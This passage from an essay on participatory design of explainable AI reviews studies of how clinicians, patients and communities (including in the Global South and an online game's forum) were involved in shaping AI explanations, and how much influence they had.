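Participants most visibly shaped the explanation interfaces. In 12 studies they helped develop or revise explanatory displays, and in others they told designers what information they would need. The review lists co-design sessions as the method in only three of the 12. A fourth, on chest radiology, has "co-design" in its title but appears under focus groups and design sessions, which shows how loosely people use the terms. When staff were involved in the displays, they mostly commented on prototypes that others had made.

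Many of the 37 papers report that participation helped, for instance by showing where developers' assumptions did not match clinical reasoning. These reports are usually teams' accounts of their own projects. Rambach and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' quality, and they found no systematic evidence from tools in routine use.

### Time, scepticism and hierarchy

Time was the most obvious barrier. Sixteen of the 37 papers mention time or organisational constraints, and teams responded by shortening feedback sessions, collecting comments asynchronously or fitting the study around clinical schedules. Only five report paying participants or giving them protected working time. Rambach and colleagues point out that without such support, participation may favour professions with more control over their hours. A nurse with eight patients, for example, usually can't move a meeting the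 way a consultant can.

Eleven papers report scepticism or uncertainty about AI. Thirteen mention difficulties from combining different groups or leaving out relevant ones. Few describe how they handled differences in rank, but Jung and colleagues, in a project on mechanical ventilation, held separate walkthroughs for doctors and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy. Twelve papers describe a trade-off between the model's performance, explainability and usability, so more time would not have resolved every disagreement.

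### What a paper's silence can show

When a paper did not mention an activity, Rambach and colleagues recorded it as "not reported" rather than absent, because they considered publications selective accounts of a project. If they had recorded unmentioned activities as absent, they would have concluded that 32 of the 37 projects (86%) gave participants neither pay nor protected time. Under their rule, at least five projects provided one or the other, and the true number could be far higher.

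Rambach and colleagues state that in most studies fairness and bias "were not explicitly discussed with users", and they take the absence of preparatory activities as a sign that teams omitted important parts of participatory design. However, their coding shows only that most authors did not report such discussions or activities.

Schwartz and colleagues reviewed clinician involvement in machine-learning decision support for hospitals. Sendak and colleagues objected that the review overlooked clinicians who worked with the developers and appeared as co-authors. In their reply, *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post*, Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) accepted that they should consistently have described involvement as "not widely reported instead of not widely practiced". But they did not accept that readers should assume a clinical co-author had been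 involved as a clinician. They argued that someone who spends all their time on research or management cannot supply the expertise of a practising user, and that papers should state what each person did.

If a paper doesn't mention payment, that is particularly weak evidence that participants were unpaid, since many authors would regard payment as an administrative detail. A paper may also leave out early involvement because the team reported it in another paper. Rambach and colleagues conclude that most of the 37 papers document participation only in individual phases and that continuous involvement was the exception. But judging by their authors and titles, three of the papers come from one project on decision support for general practitioners. They cover its requirements analysis (2023), initial design (2024) and prototype evaluation (2025), so each documents only one phase of the project.

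### Why nobody graded the participation

The other important coding decision was not to grade influence. In the review's protocol, *Challenges and Facilitation Approaches for the Participatory Design*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2024) planned to grade each study on a nine-stage model by Wright and colleagues. Stages 1 and 2 are non-participation, stages 3 to 5 are preliminary forms such as consultation, stages 6 to 8 are participation proper, and stage 9 goes beyond participation. They dropped the grade from the finished review, along with an item for the general name of the process, because papers either did not report this information or would have required "substantial interpretation".

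If a paper states only that its authors revised a ward's display after two focus groups with six doctors, readers cannot tell whether this was consultation or participation. It was consultation if the authors picked the comments they liked, and participation if the doctors voted on the changes and the authors had to follow the vote.

Without the grade, readers cannot tell from the review how many of the 37 projects shared decisions with staff. Counting the eight that used explicit co-design or participatory terms does not answer this, because those labels are unreliable. Rambach and colleagues reasonably raise the problem of tokenism, in which people formally take part but have little influence. They draw this warning from the wider literature, and their data cannot establish how many of these projects were tokenistic or that staff had real influence.

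Dropping the grade was defensible, but a column with the options "consultation", "shared decision" and "cannot tell" might have been more useful. If two reviewers had independently marked, say, 30 of the 37 papers "cannot tell", that would have been a finding about the field.

### What hospital staff want from explanations

Reviewers know more about how staff react to an explanation once they have seen it. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16 studies of healthcare professionals' views. Ten of these are also in the 2025 review, so the two reviews are not independent evidence. The 2026 review excluded studies that only asked for views before a system existed, so the preferences below are mostly responses to something already built.

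Staff mainly wanted explanations so that they could check the output, a use that nine of the 16 studies report. Dietitians using a malnutrition score, for instance, looked at the contributing factors when they doubted the result. These checks can catch a faulty input, but staff tended to accept explanations that agreed with what they already knew, and such explanations are plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Bienefeld and colleagues similarly found that clinicians used explanations to confirm existing knowledge, while developers hoped to discover new knowledge.

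Eight studies report that staff wanted information they could act on, such as a recommended next step or the factors that treatment could change. One participant saw no use in being told about a patient's history of high blood pressure, because it can't be changed. However, Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models and explanations were not designed for this purpose. Attributions are easy to mistake for causes, as a ward doctor would do if she read "breathing rate +12" as a target for treatment. Highlighting "modifiable" factors on her screen could well encourage this mistake.

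Staff in four studies had difficulty with SHAP plots or values. One complained of too many dots, and another said they were not a mathematician. Staff generally preferred a short summary with details on demand, simple bar or line charts, and related factors grouped together with the largest contributions first. They also liked whole-number percentages. A user of a heart-rhythm tool objected to a risk of 58.6% because the decimal implied an accuracy that might have no evidence behind it.

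Staff also wanted to see the patient's other results beside the explanation, but the display needs to separate the two clearly. In the Canadian COVID-19 project, doctors saw vital signs and laboratory values next to a severity score based only on the chest X-ray, and wrongly assumed that the score included them.

These preferences can conflict. Participants in one study wanted to hide factors that contributed very little, yet staff also found percentages confusing when they did not add up to 100. If the ward's model had forty inputs and the screen showed only the top five, the visible contributions would not add up to the whole score. A line for "all other factors" would solve this but add one more thing to read.

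Van Dort and colleagues call their design recommendations preliminary, and several rest on a single study. There is even less evidence about which kind of explanation staff prefer. Four of the 16 studies used several explanation techniques, but only one directly examined what participants thought of each, and it could not identify a favourite. That study was about predicting epileptic seizures, and doctors themselves have a limited understanding of what happens in the brain before a seizure.

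### Where patients appear

Patients are scarce in these reviews partly because of the selection rules. Van Dort and colleagues looked for studies with healthcare professionals, and Rambach and colleagues required clinical staff to take part, so neither review could include a project that worked only with patients. A few of the 37 papers included patients, carers or their representatives alongside staff. The review groups these participants with managers, pharmacists and technical experts, so it is impossible to tell how many studies included patients. One study of a depression tool used standardised patients, who are people trained to play patients in a simulated consultation.

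In other studies, patients appear as people with whom staff might share an explanation. In three of the studies of staff views, professionals thought explanations could help them discuss risk with patients. The dietitians, by contrast, did not mention the malnutrition score to their patients. One doctor foresaw a problem if a patient learned that the computer's recommendation differed from the doctor's advice. Patients might most want an explanation in that situation.

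More often, patients are a source of data. Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, found community involvement in 21 of an estimated 10,880 papers on AI in healthcare, or 0.2%. They used "community" to mean settings outside academic hospitals. All 21 papers used data from such settings, but only one included community stakeholders in designing the application, a program that searched medical notes for signs of child abuse. The stakeholders named in the review are paediatricians and child protection services, not families. The review's search required words such as "community" and "involve" in the title or abstract, so 0.2% is another minimum.

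*Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022) describes a Cambridge project with a patient advisory group for research on severe mental illness. Nine people applied and five became fully involved. One patient proposed a study of whether kidney function recovers when people with bipolar disorder stop taking lithium, which can damage the kidneys. The same patient warned that some people take lithium only for a few days before a blood test, so that the drug shows up in the result. The researchers had not known this and adjusted their analysis to allow for it. The results from the first few thousand patients were inconclusive.

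The researchers had decided to predict deaths among 1,706 people with schizophrenia, and discussions with patients also led them to make the model explainable. They changed one input at a time and displayed the effect on the prediction as a heatmap. A typical explanation might be that a person's predicted risk is high because of dementia and heart disease and would be much lower without them. Banerjee and colleagues do not describe patients choosing the heatmap or its wording, so patients seem to have influenced the decision to provide an explanation more than its design. The researchers also acknowledge that volunteers may not represent all patients and that the work needed a dedicated project manager.

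Patients have a more central role in mobile health tools, since they are often the users. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* cites research by Visser and colleagues in which clinicians wanted evidence-based validation, while patients valued intuitive and emotionally reassuring feedback. Hospitals should be careful with that finding, because a patient's family might well prefer a reassuring explanation, but if a nurse had entered the wrong creatinine result, reassurance would make the error harder to discover.

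### What a project report should state

Reporting guidelines already cover much of the information these reviews could not find. GRIPP2, a checklist for patient and public involvement, covers who took part, at which stages, and at what level or in what way. Rambach and colleagues noted in their protocol that the same items work for staff. In January 2026, Weirauch, Mainz and colleagues published a more specific checklist, *Consensus-based reporting guideline for participatory development and evaluation of digital health interventions*. Its 68 items were agreed over three rounds of consultation, which began with 66 experts from 23 countries and ended with ten. They include defining the participatory approach and explaining the context and level of participation. The panel had no patient or citizen representatives, an odd omission that Weirauch and colleagues acknowledge.

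*A Scoping Review of the Photographic Assessment of Donor Liver Steatosis* applied TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models, to six studies of AI that estimates the fat in donor livers. None of the studies gave any information about patient or public involvement. They date from 2018 to 2024, and the standard was published in 2024, so most of the researchers could not have followed it.

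An explicit statement that users were not involved is also useful, because reviewers can then code involvement as absent. They can't do this if a paper doesn't mention the subject. *Exploratory Mixed-Data Phenomapping and Risk-Enrichment Frameworks for Long-Term Mortality*, a study of heart patients, states that patients and the public had no part in its design, conduct or reporting.

The table lists what a later reviewer would need in order to avoid the problems described above. The ward's answers are invented.

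| What to state | What the ward's report might contain |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and who was missing | Six doctors, four of them junior; four nurses; three former patients. Nobody from the night shift could come. |
| Recruitment and pay | The ward manager suggested the staff, who had two hours off the ward. The hospital paid the patients. |
| Stages, and any related papers | Participants joined after we had trained the model but before we designed the screen. Another paper reports our earlier interviews. |
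| Which decisions were open | The reference patient, wording and layout were open. The model's inputs and the 20% threshold were not. |
| What happened to each request | Participants made 14 requests. We adopted nine and rejected five, with reasons in the appendix. |
| Who had the final say | No screen could go live without the panel's approval. The panel rejected the first version. |
| The researchers' own position | The person who led the sessions also built the model and owns shares in the company that sells it. |
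| What did not happen | No patients took part in testing. |

Rambach and colleagues found substantial conflicts of interest in four of the 37 studies. Several of these four studies' authors worked for the company behind the tool, owned shares in it or advised it.

The record of requests would probably help reviewers most, because Rambach and colleagues found it difficult to trace design decisions back to specific activities. It should include rejected requests, since a list of adopted suggestions looks much the same whether participants shared the decisions or the designers took what they liked. The team should also keep the record during the project, because a year later people are more likely to remember the suggestions they used than the ones they rejected.

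## Choosing participants and reaching communities

A project that recruits whoever is available will usually miss some people, such as night-shift staff who cannot join a hospital ward's panel. The people it misses may be those whom a bad explanation would hurt most. It is better to work out whom the project needs before asking who is free.

### Who bears the cost of a bad explanation

The list of candidates should include end users, people affected by the system, and anyone who speaks for either, such as a relative, an interpreter or a patients' organisation. In *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI for social problems in the Global South. Some of them similarly distinguished between direct and indirect end users. In a humanitarian aid project, the direct users are officials who decide whom to prioritise, and the indirect users are citizens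 who do or do not get the aid. The same group can have different roles in different projects. Farmers were direct users in one interviewee's work and indirect users in another's, where the direct users were banks.

In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) extend the list to people who influence AI systems but have no direct relationship with them, such as those whose online posts become training data. On the ward, these would include thousands of past patients whose records trained the model. Ajmani and colleagues also describe activists and well-meaning practitioners who act as go-betweens for such people. But they ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system. If so, a hospital could not meet with all of its stakeholders.

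One way to shorten the list is to ask how a bad explanation would harm each person, and whether that person could notice and correct it. The table gives invented examples for the ward.

| Person | What a bad explanation could cost | Chance of noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | Time, a wrong decision, blame afterwards | Good, if she checks the blood results herself |
| Night nurse | Needless extra checks, or a deterioration she has to answer for | Fair, since she is at the bedside |
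| Patient | The wrong treatment or a late transfer | Poor |
| Relative or interpreter | Passing on a false reason | Poor |
| Past patient whose record trained the model | Little, from this explanation | None |

Patients have the most to lose and are badly placed to protect themselves, which is a strong reason to include them or their families on the panel. But they do not know what a doctor can take in at three in the morning, so having the most to lose is a weak reason to let them choose the chart. A panel needs both the people with the most to lose, who have the strongest democratic claim to take part, and the people who do the work, who have the necessary knowledge.

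### Who is usually missing

In *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022) carried out the first systematic review of XAI research in that part of the world. Between August and October 2021, they searched the ACM's digital library, Google Scholar and preprints, pairing each of eight terms for XAI with each of 24 others, such as "rural", "farmers" and "India". They found 208 papers and cut these to 115 by removing duplicates, general surveys and papers with the search terms only in their references. Closer reading left 16, all from 2019 to 2021.

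Thirteen of the 16 papers applied a technical XAI method, and all 13 used at least some local data. Only three engaged with the system's intended users, and only one deployed a system.

The three projects involved people in different ways. One trained a model on survey data from more than 10,000 female sex workers in India to find out what influenced safe sex, and the review doesn't mention the women helping to design the explanation. In another, researchers interviewed community health workers in rural India about how AI tools would fit into their work. The third was an IBM tool that forecast clothing sales for an Indian fashion house. Its researchers consulted the clothing designers and buyers throughout, explained the forecasts with SHAP and counterfactuals, and deployed the result. The fashion project is the clearest case of users shaping an explanation, although most of the 16 papers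 were about health or public policy.

Six of the papers Okolo and colleagues reviewed focused on India and only one on Africa. They attribute India's share to its many universities and corporate laboratories. Their search may also have contributed, since India, Kenya and South Africa were the only countries they searched for by name. The search covered only papers in English, so it could have missed work from Latin America in particular.

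Nobody seems to have repeated this count since, although other reviews have looked at who takes part in user studies. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined more than 200 XAI user studies and found that most showed no awareness that people in different cultures may want different explanations, lacked diverse samples, and drew conclusions that went beyond the people tested. It also examined more than 30 earlier literature reviews, which had not mentioned the problem. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) covers 79 papers from 2019 to 2024, of which 17 included both technical and non-technical users. It also covers disability, which matters because many explanations are coloured charts that a blind person cannot use.

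In *Inclusive and Explainable AI Systems*, Girard, Zowghi and colleagues (2024) looked for research that connected explanation with inclusion, by which they mean actively involving people with diverse attributes who affect an AI system or are affected by it. They searched four databases for papers from January 2018 to March 2023 and added 14 papers from a secondary search. This gave them 154 records, or 131 without duplicates, of which they kept 18. The search relied on words beginning with "inclu", so it could have missed, for example, a paper about explanations for deaf users that never used such a word.

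They conclude that researchers have not thoroughly considered people's cultural background, personal experience or knowledge of AI when choosing an explanation method. They also find that almost none of the papers deal with historical discrimination. One study in the set shows how a project about fairness can leave out the people it affects. It asked six urban planners from different countries to work on the fair allocation of resources in New York, while the city's residents appeared only as categories in the data.

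Girard and colleagues also conclude that most papers consider the people affected by AI systems and overlook those who influence them. But they define these two categories one way in the text and the opposite way in their table, so it is unclear which group the papers neglected. Either way, their recommendation to involve affected people in the design and under-represented groups in the evaluation is sensible.

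### "They would not understand it anyway"

All 12 practitioners whom Okolo and Lin interviewed thought XAI would help their own work, but only three used it. Some others said they used it but could not name a method, so Okolo and Lin counted them as non-users. Most of the reasons for not using it were practical, including the effort of fitting the methods into existing work, the expertise needed to interpret them, a lack of computing power and the limits of particular projects. Two interviewees saw little need for it. Ten of the 12 worked at least partly in academia, where a publication may count for more than a usable explanation, and one said the main practical benefit of XAI was in presenting results in papers.

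Some also doubted that explanations would help end users with little digital or AI literacy. The two interviewees cited for this difficulty were talking about policymakers and bankers, rather than farmers or villagers. One added that even people with engineering backgrounds find the models hard to understand.

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper about training for community health workers in rural India, provides better evidence for this doubt. It describes two earlier studies of such workers. In one, they were fairly receptive to AI but often treated its output as infallible. In the other, they widely misinterpreted even simple visual explanations of a diagnostic prediction. A worker who misreads an explanation and also assumes that the system is right could be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

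That is a good reason not to give these workers the existing charts, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the design. Hospital staff with university degrees also had trouble with SHAP plots, and nobody concluded that explanations are useless to doctors. When a format fails the people who need it, a team is unlikely to find a better one without them. Another of Okolo and Lin's interviewees said that people who do not understand a system will use it incorrectly, and a different one said that an explanation lets users dispute the model and apply their own expertise.

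Users also want explanations of AI systems. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) describes dairy farmers in Kenya who used software that diagnosed diseases in cows from photographs. They wanted to know how it worked but had no way to find out, and the local technicians who helped them could not explain it. Some herders complained that it regularly labelled their Boran and Sahiwal cattle as undernourished. These breeds are naturally lean, and the software's template for a healthy weight resembled heavier Western breeds such as the Holstein. The herders did not need a technical explanation such as a SHAP plot to ask whether the system suited local conditions. They suspected that it did not but could not confirm it.

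An explanation can also come from a person. At a women's health organisation in Tanzania, an AI system interpreted ultrasound scans and sometimes flagged a concern without giving a reason, which worried some women. The local midwives and health specialists asked the mostly foreign development team for training. Some of them then explained the measurements to the women in Swahili, described possible errors and said when a woman might need a follow-up. Effoduh observed that this improved understanding and trust, though he reports no test of either, and a midwife's explanation can be plausible but wrong just as easily as one on a screen. Because the midwives deliver the explanations, anyone designing them there should recruit midwives as well as patients.

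These cases show that people with low digital literacy have questions, and that the usual charts are only one way to answer them. They do not prove that an explanation would help these people make better decisions.

Leaving out the people affected by a system's decisions also changes the purpose of the explanation. One of Okolo and Lin's interviewees, who worked on aid, wanted end users to have a general sense of the algorithm and feel comfortable with it, but did not expect them to understand individual eligibility decisions. That may be enough for an official, but a family refused aid needs to know about its own case, because feeling comfortable with the algorithm doesn't help if the refusal was a mistake.

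### What an educated sample in Bangladesh can support

*A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) aims to make health apps explainable in places with few doctors and low digital literacy. The researchers surveyed 137 people in Bangladesh who had each used one of three symptom-checking apps for a real health concern. They then held interviews and a focus group with 20 others: ten doctors, six XAI experts and four app developers.

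The survey respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. About two thirds were aged 18 to 24, only four were over 40, and 88% had or were studying for an undergraduate degree. They all had smartphones and could read English, because the three apps did not work in Bangla. None of the 20 people in the second phase were patients.

This sample can support some useful conclusions. Some educated young people who read English well still found the apps' reasoning unclear, and one complained of receiving a diagnosis without being told how or why, so literacy isn't the only problem. The four developers described explanation features as absent, minimal or inconsistent. Islam and colleagues estimate that Bangladesh has only 10 to 15 active teams developing such apps, so four developers may be a fair share of the field, though they acknowledge that no register exists to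 check the estimate.

The sample cannot show what people who read little or no English need. Islam and colleagues call it a "best-case scenario" and argue that any problems of trust or explanation would be much greater among people who don't speak English. This is plausible for understanding, but these people might trust AI more, not less. In the same survey, the least educated group gave the highest ratings, an average of 4.67 out of 5, against 3.14 for people who had completed a degree. The groups had only three and 14 respondents, so the comparison proves very little. Still, it is consistent with the Indian health workers' belief that AI was infallible, and it suggests that too much trust may be the greater danger for less educated users.

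The study also draws the strong conclusion that users do not care how an app works internally, based on finding no significant difference between the three apps. A survey of this kind can miss a real difference. About 46 people rated each app, roughly half of all respondents had never used a health app, and one of the three apps used fixed rules instead of machine learning.

A more awkward problem is that experts spoke for the missing patients. They suggested videos and pictures for people who read little, which may be good advice. But one doctor wanted apps to restrict access by education, and another said that even an officially endorsed app should be for doctors, not patients. They were concerned about safety, since a doctor who hears "chest pain" can ask follow-up questions that an app may not. No patients who live far from any doctor took part, and they might have seen things differently.

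The framework has five parts: collaboration between people and AI, with clinical validation; transparent reasoning; personalisation; cultural and linguistic relevance; and safeguards for trust and ethics. These are reasonable topics to raise with a community, but the study was a consultation, because the researchers asked for views and then wrote the framework themselves. They have not yet tested it with a prototype. They suggest early on that the findings could transfer to countries such as India, Nigeria and Indonesia, but the warning in their limitations, that the findings may not hold even across South Asia, is more reliable.

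Islam and colleagues justify the sample by noting that no Bangla health app with explanations existed. A design study, unlike a survey about existing apps, doesn't need one. The graphic workers in UTOPIA designed with paper boxes in place of machines they did not have. A team in rural Bangladesh could read out three versions of an explanation in Bangla, with drawings, and ask people what they would do next. Islam and colleagues do name participatory design with illiterate and non-English-speaking people as an urgent next step.

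### When people explain a system to each other

Working with a farming community differs from interviewing twenty farmers separately. Members of a community share rules and a history, and they explain a system to one another whether or not its designers provide an explanation. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied this in *League of Legends*, an online game in which teams of strangers often insult each other.

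Since 2014 the game developer Riot Games has used an AI-led system to punish abusive players, with penalties from chat restrictions to permanent bans. Players report one another, and the system decides based on the reports and the match chat. A punished player could get a notice with a link to the offending chat. Kou and Gui first tried interviews but stopped after six, because people could not recall in detail how they had made sense of their penalties. In January and February 2019 they instead collected 112 threads and 3,970 comments from Riot's official forum.

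They found that players wanted three kinds of explanation from each other. The first was about the community's rules. For example, a player who had called a teammate a "braindead monkey" considered this relatively mild, and another player replied that it was not. The second was about how the system worked, such as whether it took context into account, since "kill yourself" can be tactical advice in this game. The third was about what to do next, such as appealing to Riot's staff or turning off chat with the opposing team.

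In the first case, the punished player already knew which words had led to the punishment, so a feature attribution highlighting them would have added almost nothing. The dispute was about whether the player deserved a 14-day suspension, and arguing that point took someone who knew the game's norms. Testing whether individual players understood the notice would not have revealed this.

Members can also mislead each other. One player claimed that a punished account would have a clean record after about nine months, and another called this "dangerously untrue" and said there was no fixed period. Riot had not released the technical details, so Kou and Gui could not check such claims. If Riot had later published a faithful explanation, players would have had to weigh it against several plausible ones they already believed. Something similar could happen on the ward if the night nurses had told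 each other for years that the alert always goes off for dialysis patients. A nurse recruited from another ward would not know about this belief, and the new screen might not correct it.

A project with a community needs people from different sides of a dispute. Kou and Gui recommend inviting both punished and "innocent" players to work with the platform. It would also make sense to include the people others turn to for answers, and to do some of the work where members already talk.

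Kou and Gui warn, however, that a community's established norms can marginalise newcomers and minority groups, and they cite criticism of gaming culture as masculine and toxic. In most of the exchanges they quote about whether a penalty was fair, the player who replied sided with the system. A panel of the forum's regulars might produce explanations that suit regulars better than other players. It might also miss players who quit the game after a suspension, since they might never have posted on the forum.

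### Recruitment, pay and language

Each recruitment method leaves some people out. The last column of the table is an inference from how the researchers recruited, not something they measured.

| Study | How the researchers found people | Pay | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okolo and Lin | Social media, email lists, direct emails | None | Practitioners who do not speak English |
| Islam and colleagues (interviews and focus group) | The lead researcher's contacts, then their referrals | None, but tea and snacks | Anyone outside those professional circles |
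| Ajmani and colleagues | Researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists, moderators' forums | A $25 gift card for about an hour | People who belong to no such group |
| Kou and Gui | Existing forum posts | Not applicable | Players who never posted |

Referrals are a good way to reach people who would ignore a stranger's email, but the people recruited tend to agree with each other. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably more interested in technology, and more optimistic about it, than most people. An organisation such as the Tanzanian health charity can introduce a team to a community but may choose the most agreeable people, as may a ward manager who suggests which nurses should attend. Recruiting through two unconnected routes, such as the manager and an open notice in the staff room, is a simple way to guard against this.

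Ajmani and colleagues also decided in advance which roles they needed. They interviewed three people from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Some people belonged to more than one group, including a woman who became an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker. A ward could do the same, reserving two places for night staff and one for a patient who needs an interpreter, and recruiting until those places were filled.

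Unpaid work is easier for a salaried researcher than for someone who loses a day's wages. Interviewing professionals without paying them, as Okolo and Lin did, may do little harm, but unpaid interviews with market traders or care workers would mostly attract those who could afford to come. Payment should cover travel and childcare as well as time. If participants receive state benefits, the team should first check that payment will not reduce those benefits.

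Language affects both what researchers hear and what they design. Islam and colleagues conducted their interviews in Bangla but took notes in English. For the focus group, they produced a full Bangla transcript, coded it in Bangla and checked that translated quotations kept their meaning. They acknowledge that some nuance may still have been lost. Exact wording matters more than usual in a project about explanations, because participants' words may end up on the screen.

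*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that patients in sub-Saharan Africa should get a plain account, in the relevant local language, of what an AI system found and why. Translating a finished explanation will not always achieve this. The Kenyan software could have told a herder in perfect Swahili that his cow was underweight while still comparing a Boran with something like a Holstein. Local people need to be present when the team chooses the comparison, well before anyone translates the text.

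### What a few people can represent

Suppose one patient in ten would misread the ward's printed sheet in a dangerous way. If the hospital picked three patients at random, the chance of including at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Raising the chance to 90% would take 22 patients. Few design panels can have that many, so it makes sense to deliberately recruit people who are likely to have trouble, such as those with poor eyesight or little English. However, the hospital can't use a panel chosen this way to estimate how common a problem is. If two of the three patients misread the sheet, the hospital would know that the sheet needs work, but it couldn't conclude that two thirds of all patients would misread it.

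Some patients cannot take part however hard the hospital tries. The patients most harmed by a misleading explanation may have died. Others are too ill, or do not want to think about the ward again. Bereaved relatives can describe some of what happened, but the hospital will not hear from them if it invites only grateful former patients.

Nobody on the panel can speak for a whole group either. A former patient knows what it was like to be moved to intensive care without being told why, but she does not know what every patient wants, and her views may change after six months of meetings with doctors. The hospital can ask her about her own experience and show a draft of the patient sheet to people outside the panel before approving it. If a participant proposes restricting people who are absent, as with the doctor who wanted to keep less educated people off health apps, the team should ask some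 of those people before it acts.

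## Deciding how much influence participants have

Recruiting the right people does not guarantee them influence. For example, a hospital could put night nurses, bereaved relatives and an interpreter on a panel about its alert screen and still make every decision itself. Reviewers of hospital tools could not grade participants' influence because papers seldom report it, but a team starting a project can decide in advance how much influence participants will have over each decision.

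### Consult, include, collaborate, own

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework for deciding how much influence participants have, drawn from nine traditions that range from user-centred design to theories of democracy. Anyone planning or judging a project starts by asking why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes. Each answer can fall anywhere on a scale with four modes.

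In the consult mode, participants state preferences, so the ward's nurses might rank three charts. In the include mode, they discuss options that others drew up, which lets the nurses hear why the doctors disagree and perhaps change their minds. In the collaborate mode, they help create the options and might draw a fourth chart. In the own mode, they decide the outcome and how to reach it, including who attends and whether a majority is enough.

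Delgado and colleagues intend the scale to describe projects and do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. A project can also be at different points on the scale for different questions. If the hospital let a panel choose the model's inputs, but only by ticking boxes in a survey, the panel could decide a great deal, but the form of participation would still be consultation.

### What 80 projects put on the table

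They then coded 80 computing and AI conference papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. The table gives the number of projects in brackets.

| Question | What most projects did | What few or none did |
|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | Aimed to improve the user experience (80) | Let participants shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
| What is on the table? | Opened the user interface (80) | Opened the model's type, inputs, objective or thresholds (8); let participants rule out AI (0) |
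| Who is involved? | Let project leaders choose the participants (74) | Chose them through a relationship with a community (6) |
| What form does participation take? | Collected preferences or values (68) | Discussed the participatory process itself with participants early on (0) |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 met their participants only once. Delgado and colleagues conclude that participatory AI is mostly consultation.

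The reviewers acknowledge that the zero for ruling out AI is partly due to how they chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have written a paper about designing an AI system. The other low numbers are harder to dismiss because the projects described their own methods as participatory.

In this coding, explanations count as part of the user interface. Every team was willing to discuss the interface, which is encouraging in one way, but Delgado and colleagues treat it as a sign of limited influence because the interface does not link directly to the algorithm. The boundary between interface and algorithm is less clear for explanations. The choice of a reference patient looks like a display setting, but it changes every contribution in the ward's SHAP chart. A panel that chose the reference patient would have more influence than one that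 chose the colour of the bars, though both choices would be coded as interface design.

### Why projects stop at consultation

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written papers in the set. Many had wanted to give participants more say than they managed to. In companies, senior managers set the targets, and one interviewee described having to fight management to get participants' interests included. One industry researcher said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Academics needed quick publications and funding, and some worked in semester-long projects that ended before they could build relationships with participants. In public services, the law could determine who was allowed to take part. Often the decision to introduce the AI had already been made, and the only open question was how to do it.

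Teams short of time also used substitutes for the people affected. Teachers stood in for children, employees spoke for customers from similar backgrounds, and some projects trained a model on people's preferences and used its predictions as their votes. An interviewee who had built such a model for allocating resources found that people's priorities changed during the exercise. Someone might at first want resources to go nearby, then start to wonder about poverty elsewhere after comparing several cases. Most of the 80 projects relied on preferences collected in a single meeting, and such changes are a good reason to be wary of them.

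All these accounts come from organisers, who may find it easier to blame the budget than their own reluctance to give up control. Delgado and colleagues did not interview any participants and identify this as a gap.

For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 organisers, mostly from projects that researchers had recognised as collaborative. Even in these projects, the organisers decided who took part, what they took part in, and how the team used their contributions. Some doubted that wider participation was desirable. One, who worked on a diagnostic tool, said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms and that "innovation is not a consensus-building process".

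### Newer reviews

In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton collected 95 projects from 2017 to 2024. They searched Google and YouTube as well as Google Scholar, in English and Spanish, so they could include projects by governments and charities that may never publish an academic paper. They stopped when further projects added no new region, theory, form of participation or method. The collection therefore shows what is possible but not how common it is.

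They mainly looked at which development tasks participants share, not how much power participants had, and found examples at almost every stage. Methods for defining the problem and designing interfaces were the best developed. Nurses helped design the interface of a sepsis tool, for instance, and another team used interviews and workshops to design explainable AI for kidney transplantation. But the tasks participants share are an unreliable guide to their power. In WeBuildAI, a project that matched food donations with recipients, participants scored how much weight the algorithm should give to each factor and later chose the model that best expressed their beliefs. Few projects open the model to this extent, but Corsi, Melis and colleagues object in *From inclusion to illusion* that participants could only select from options that others had defined. Both descriptions can be right, because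 WeBuildAI opened many decisions to participants but used a form of participation close to consultation.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) built on this collection to produce an atlas of 131 projects. It includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Participation was most common in problem definition, evaluation and governance, and less common in developing or training models. Because the atlas excludes projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions, it cannot show what share of all projects give them influence.

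Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, reviewed research where one would expect participants to have unusual power. They searched the ACM's library for articles on participatory AI, design and justice published between January 2019 and July 2025, and narrowed 202 results to 26. Only five described or recommended a partnership in which participants shared power. The largest group, ten articles, involved little more than an exchange of information. The rest ranged from testing and consulting to joint research that paid no formal attention to power.

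These codes are rough. Several of the articles are theoretical and had no participants, and the review also cites two of the ten as examples of a truly symmetrical partnership. Lupetti and colleagues also label a 2019 study inconsistently, describing Wang and colleagues' work with clinicians on explainable diagnosis as co-design in one passage and as consulting in another.

Still, their review shows that being consulted early does not guarantee influence. Eighteen of the 26 articles focus on defining the problem, the earliest stage, but only four of those 18 are among the partnerships. Participants can also have influence when they join late, as in some of the Global South projects that Cooper and Zafiroglu heard about, where they evaluated a finished model and could decide whether it was ready to use. Counts of the stage at which people take part therefore do not measure influence, and such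 counts are nearly all that exist for explainable AI.

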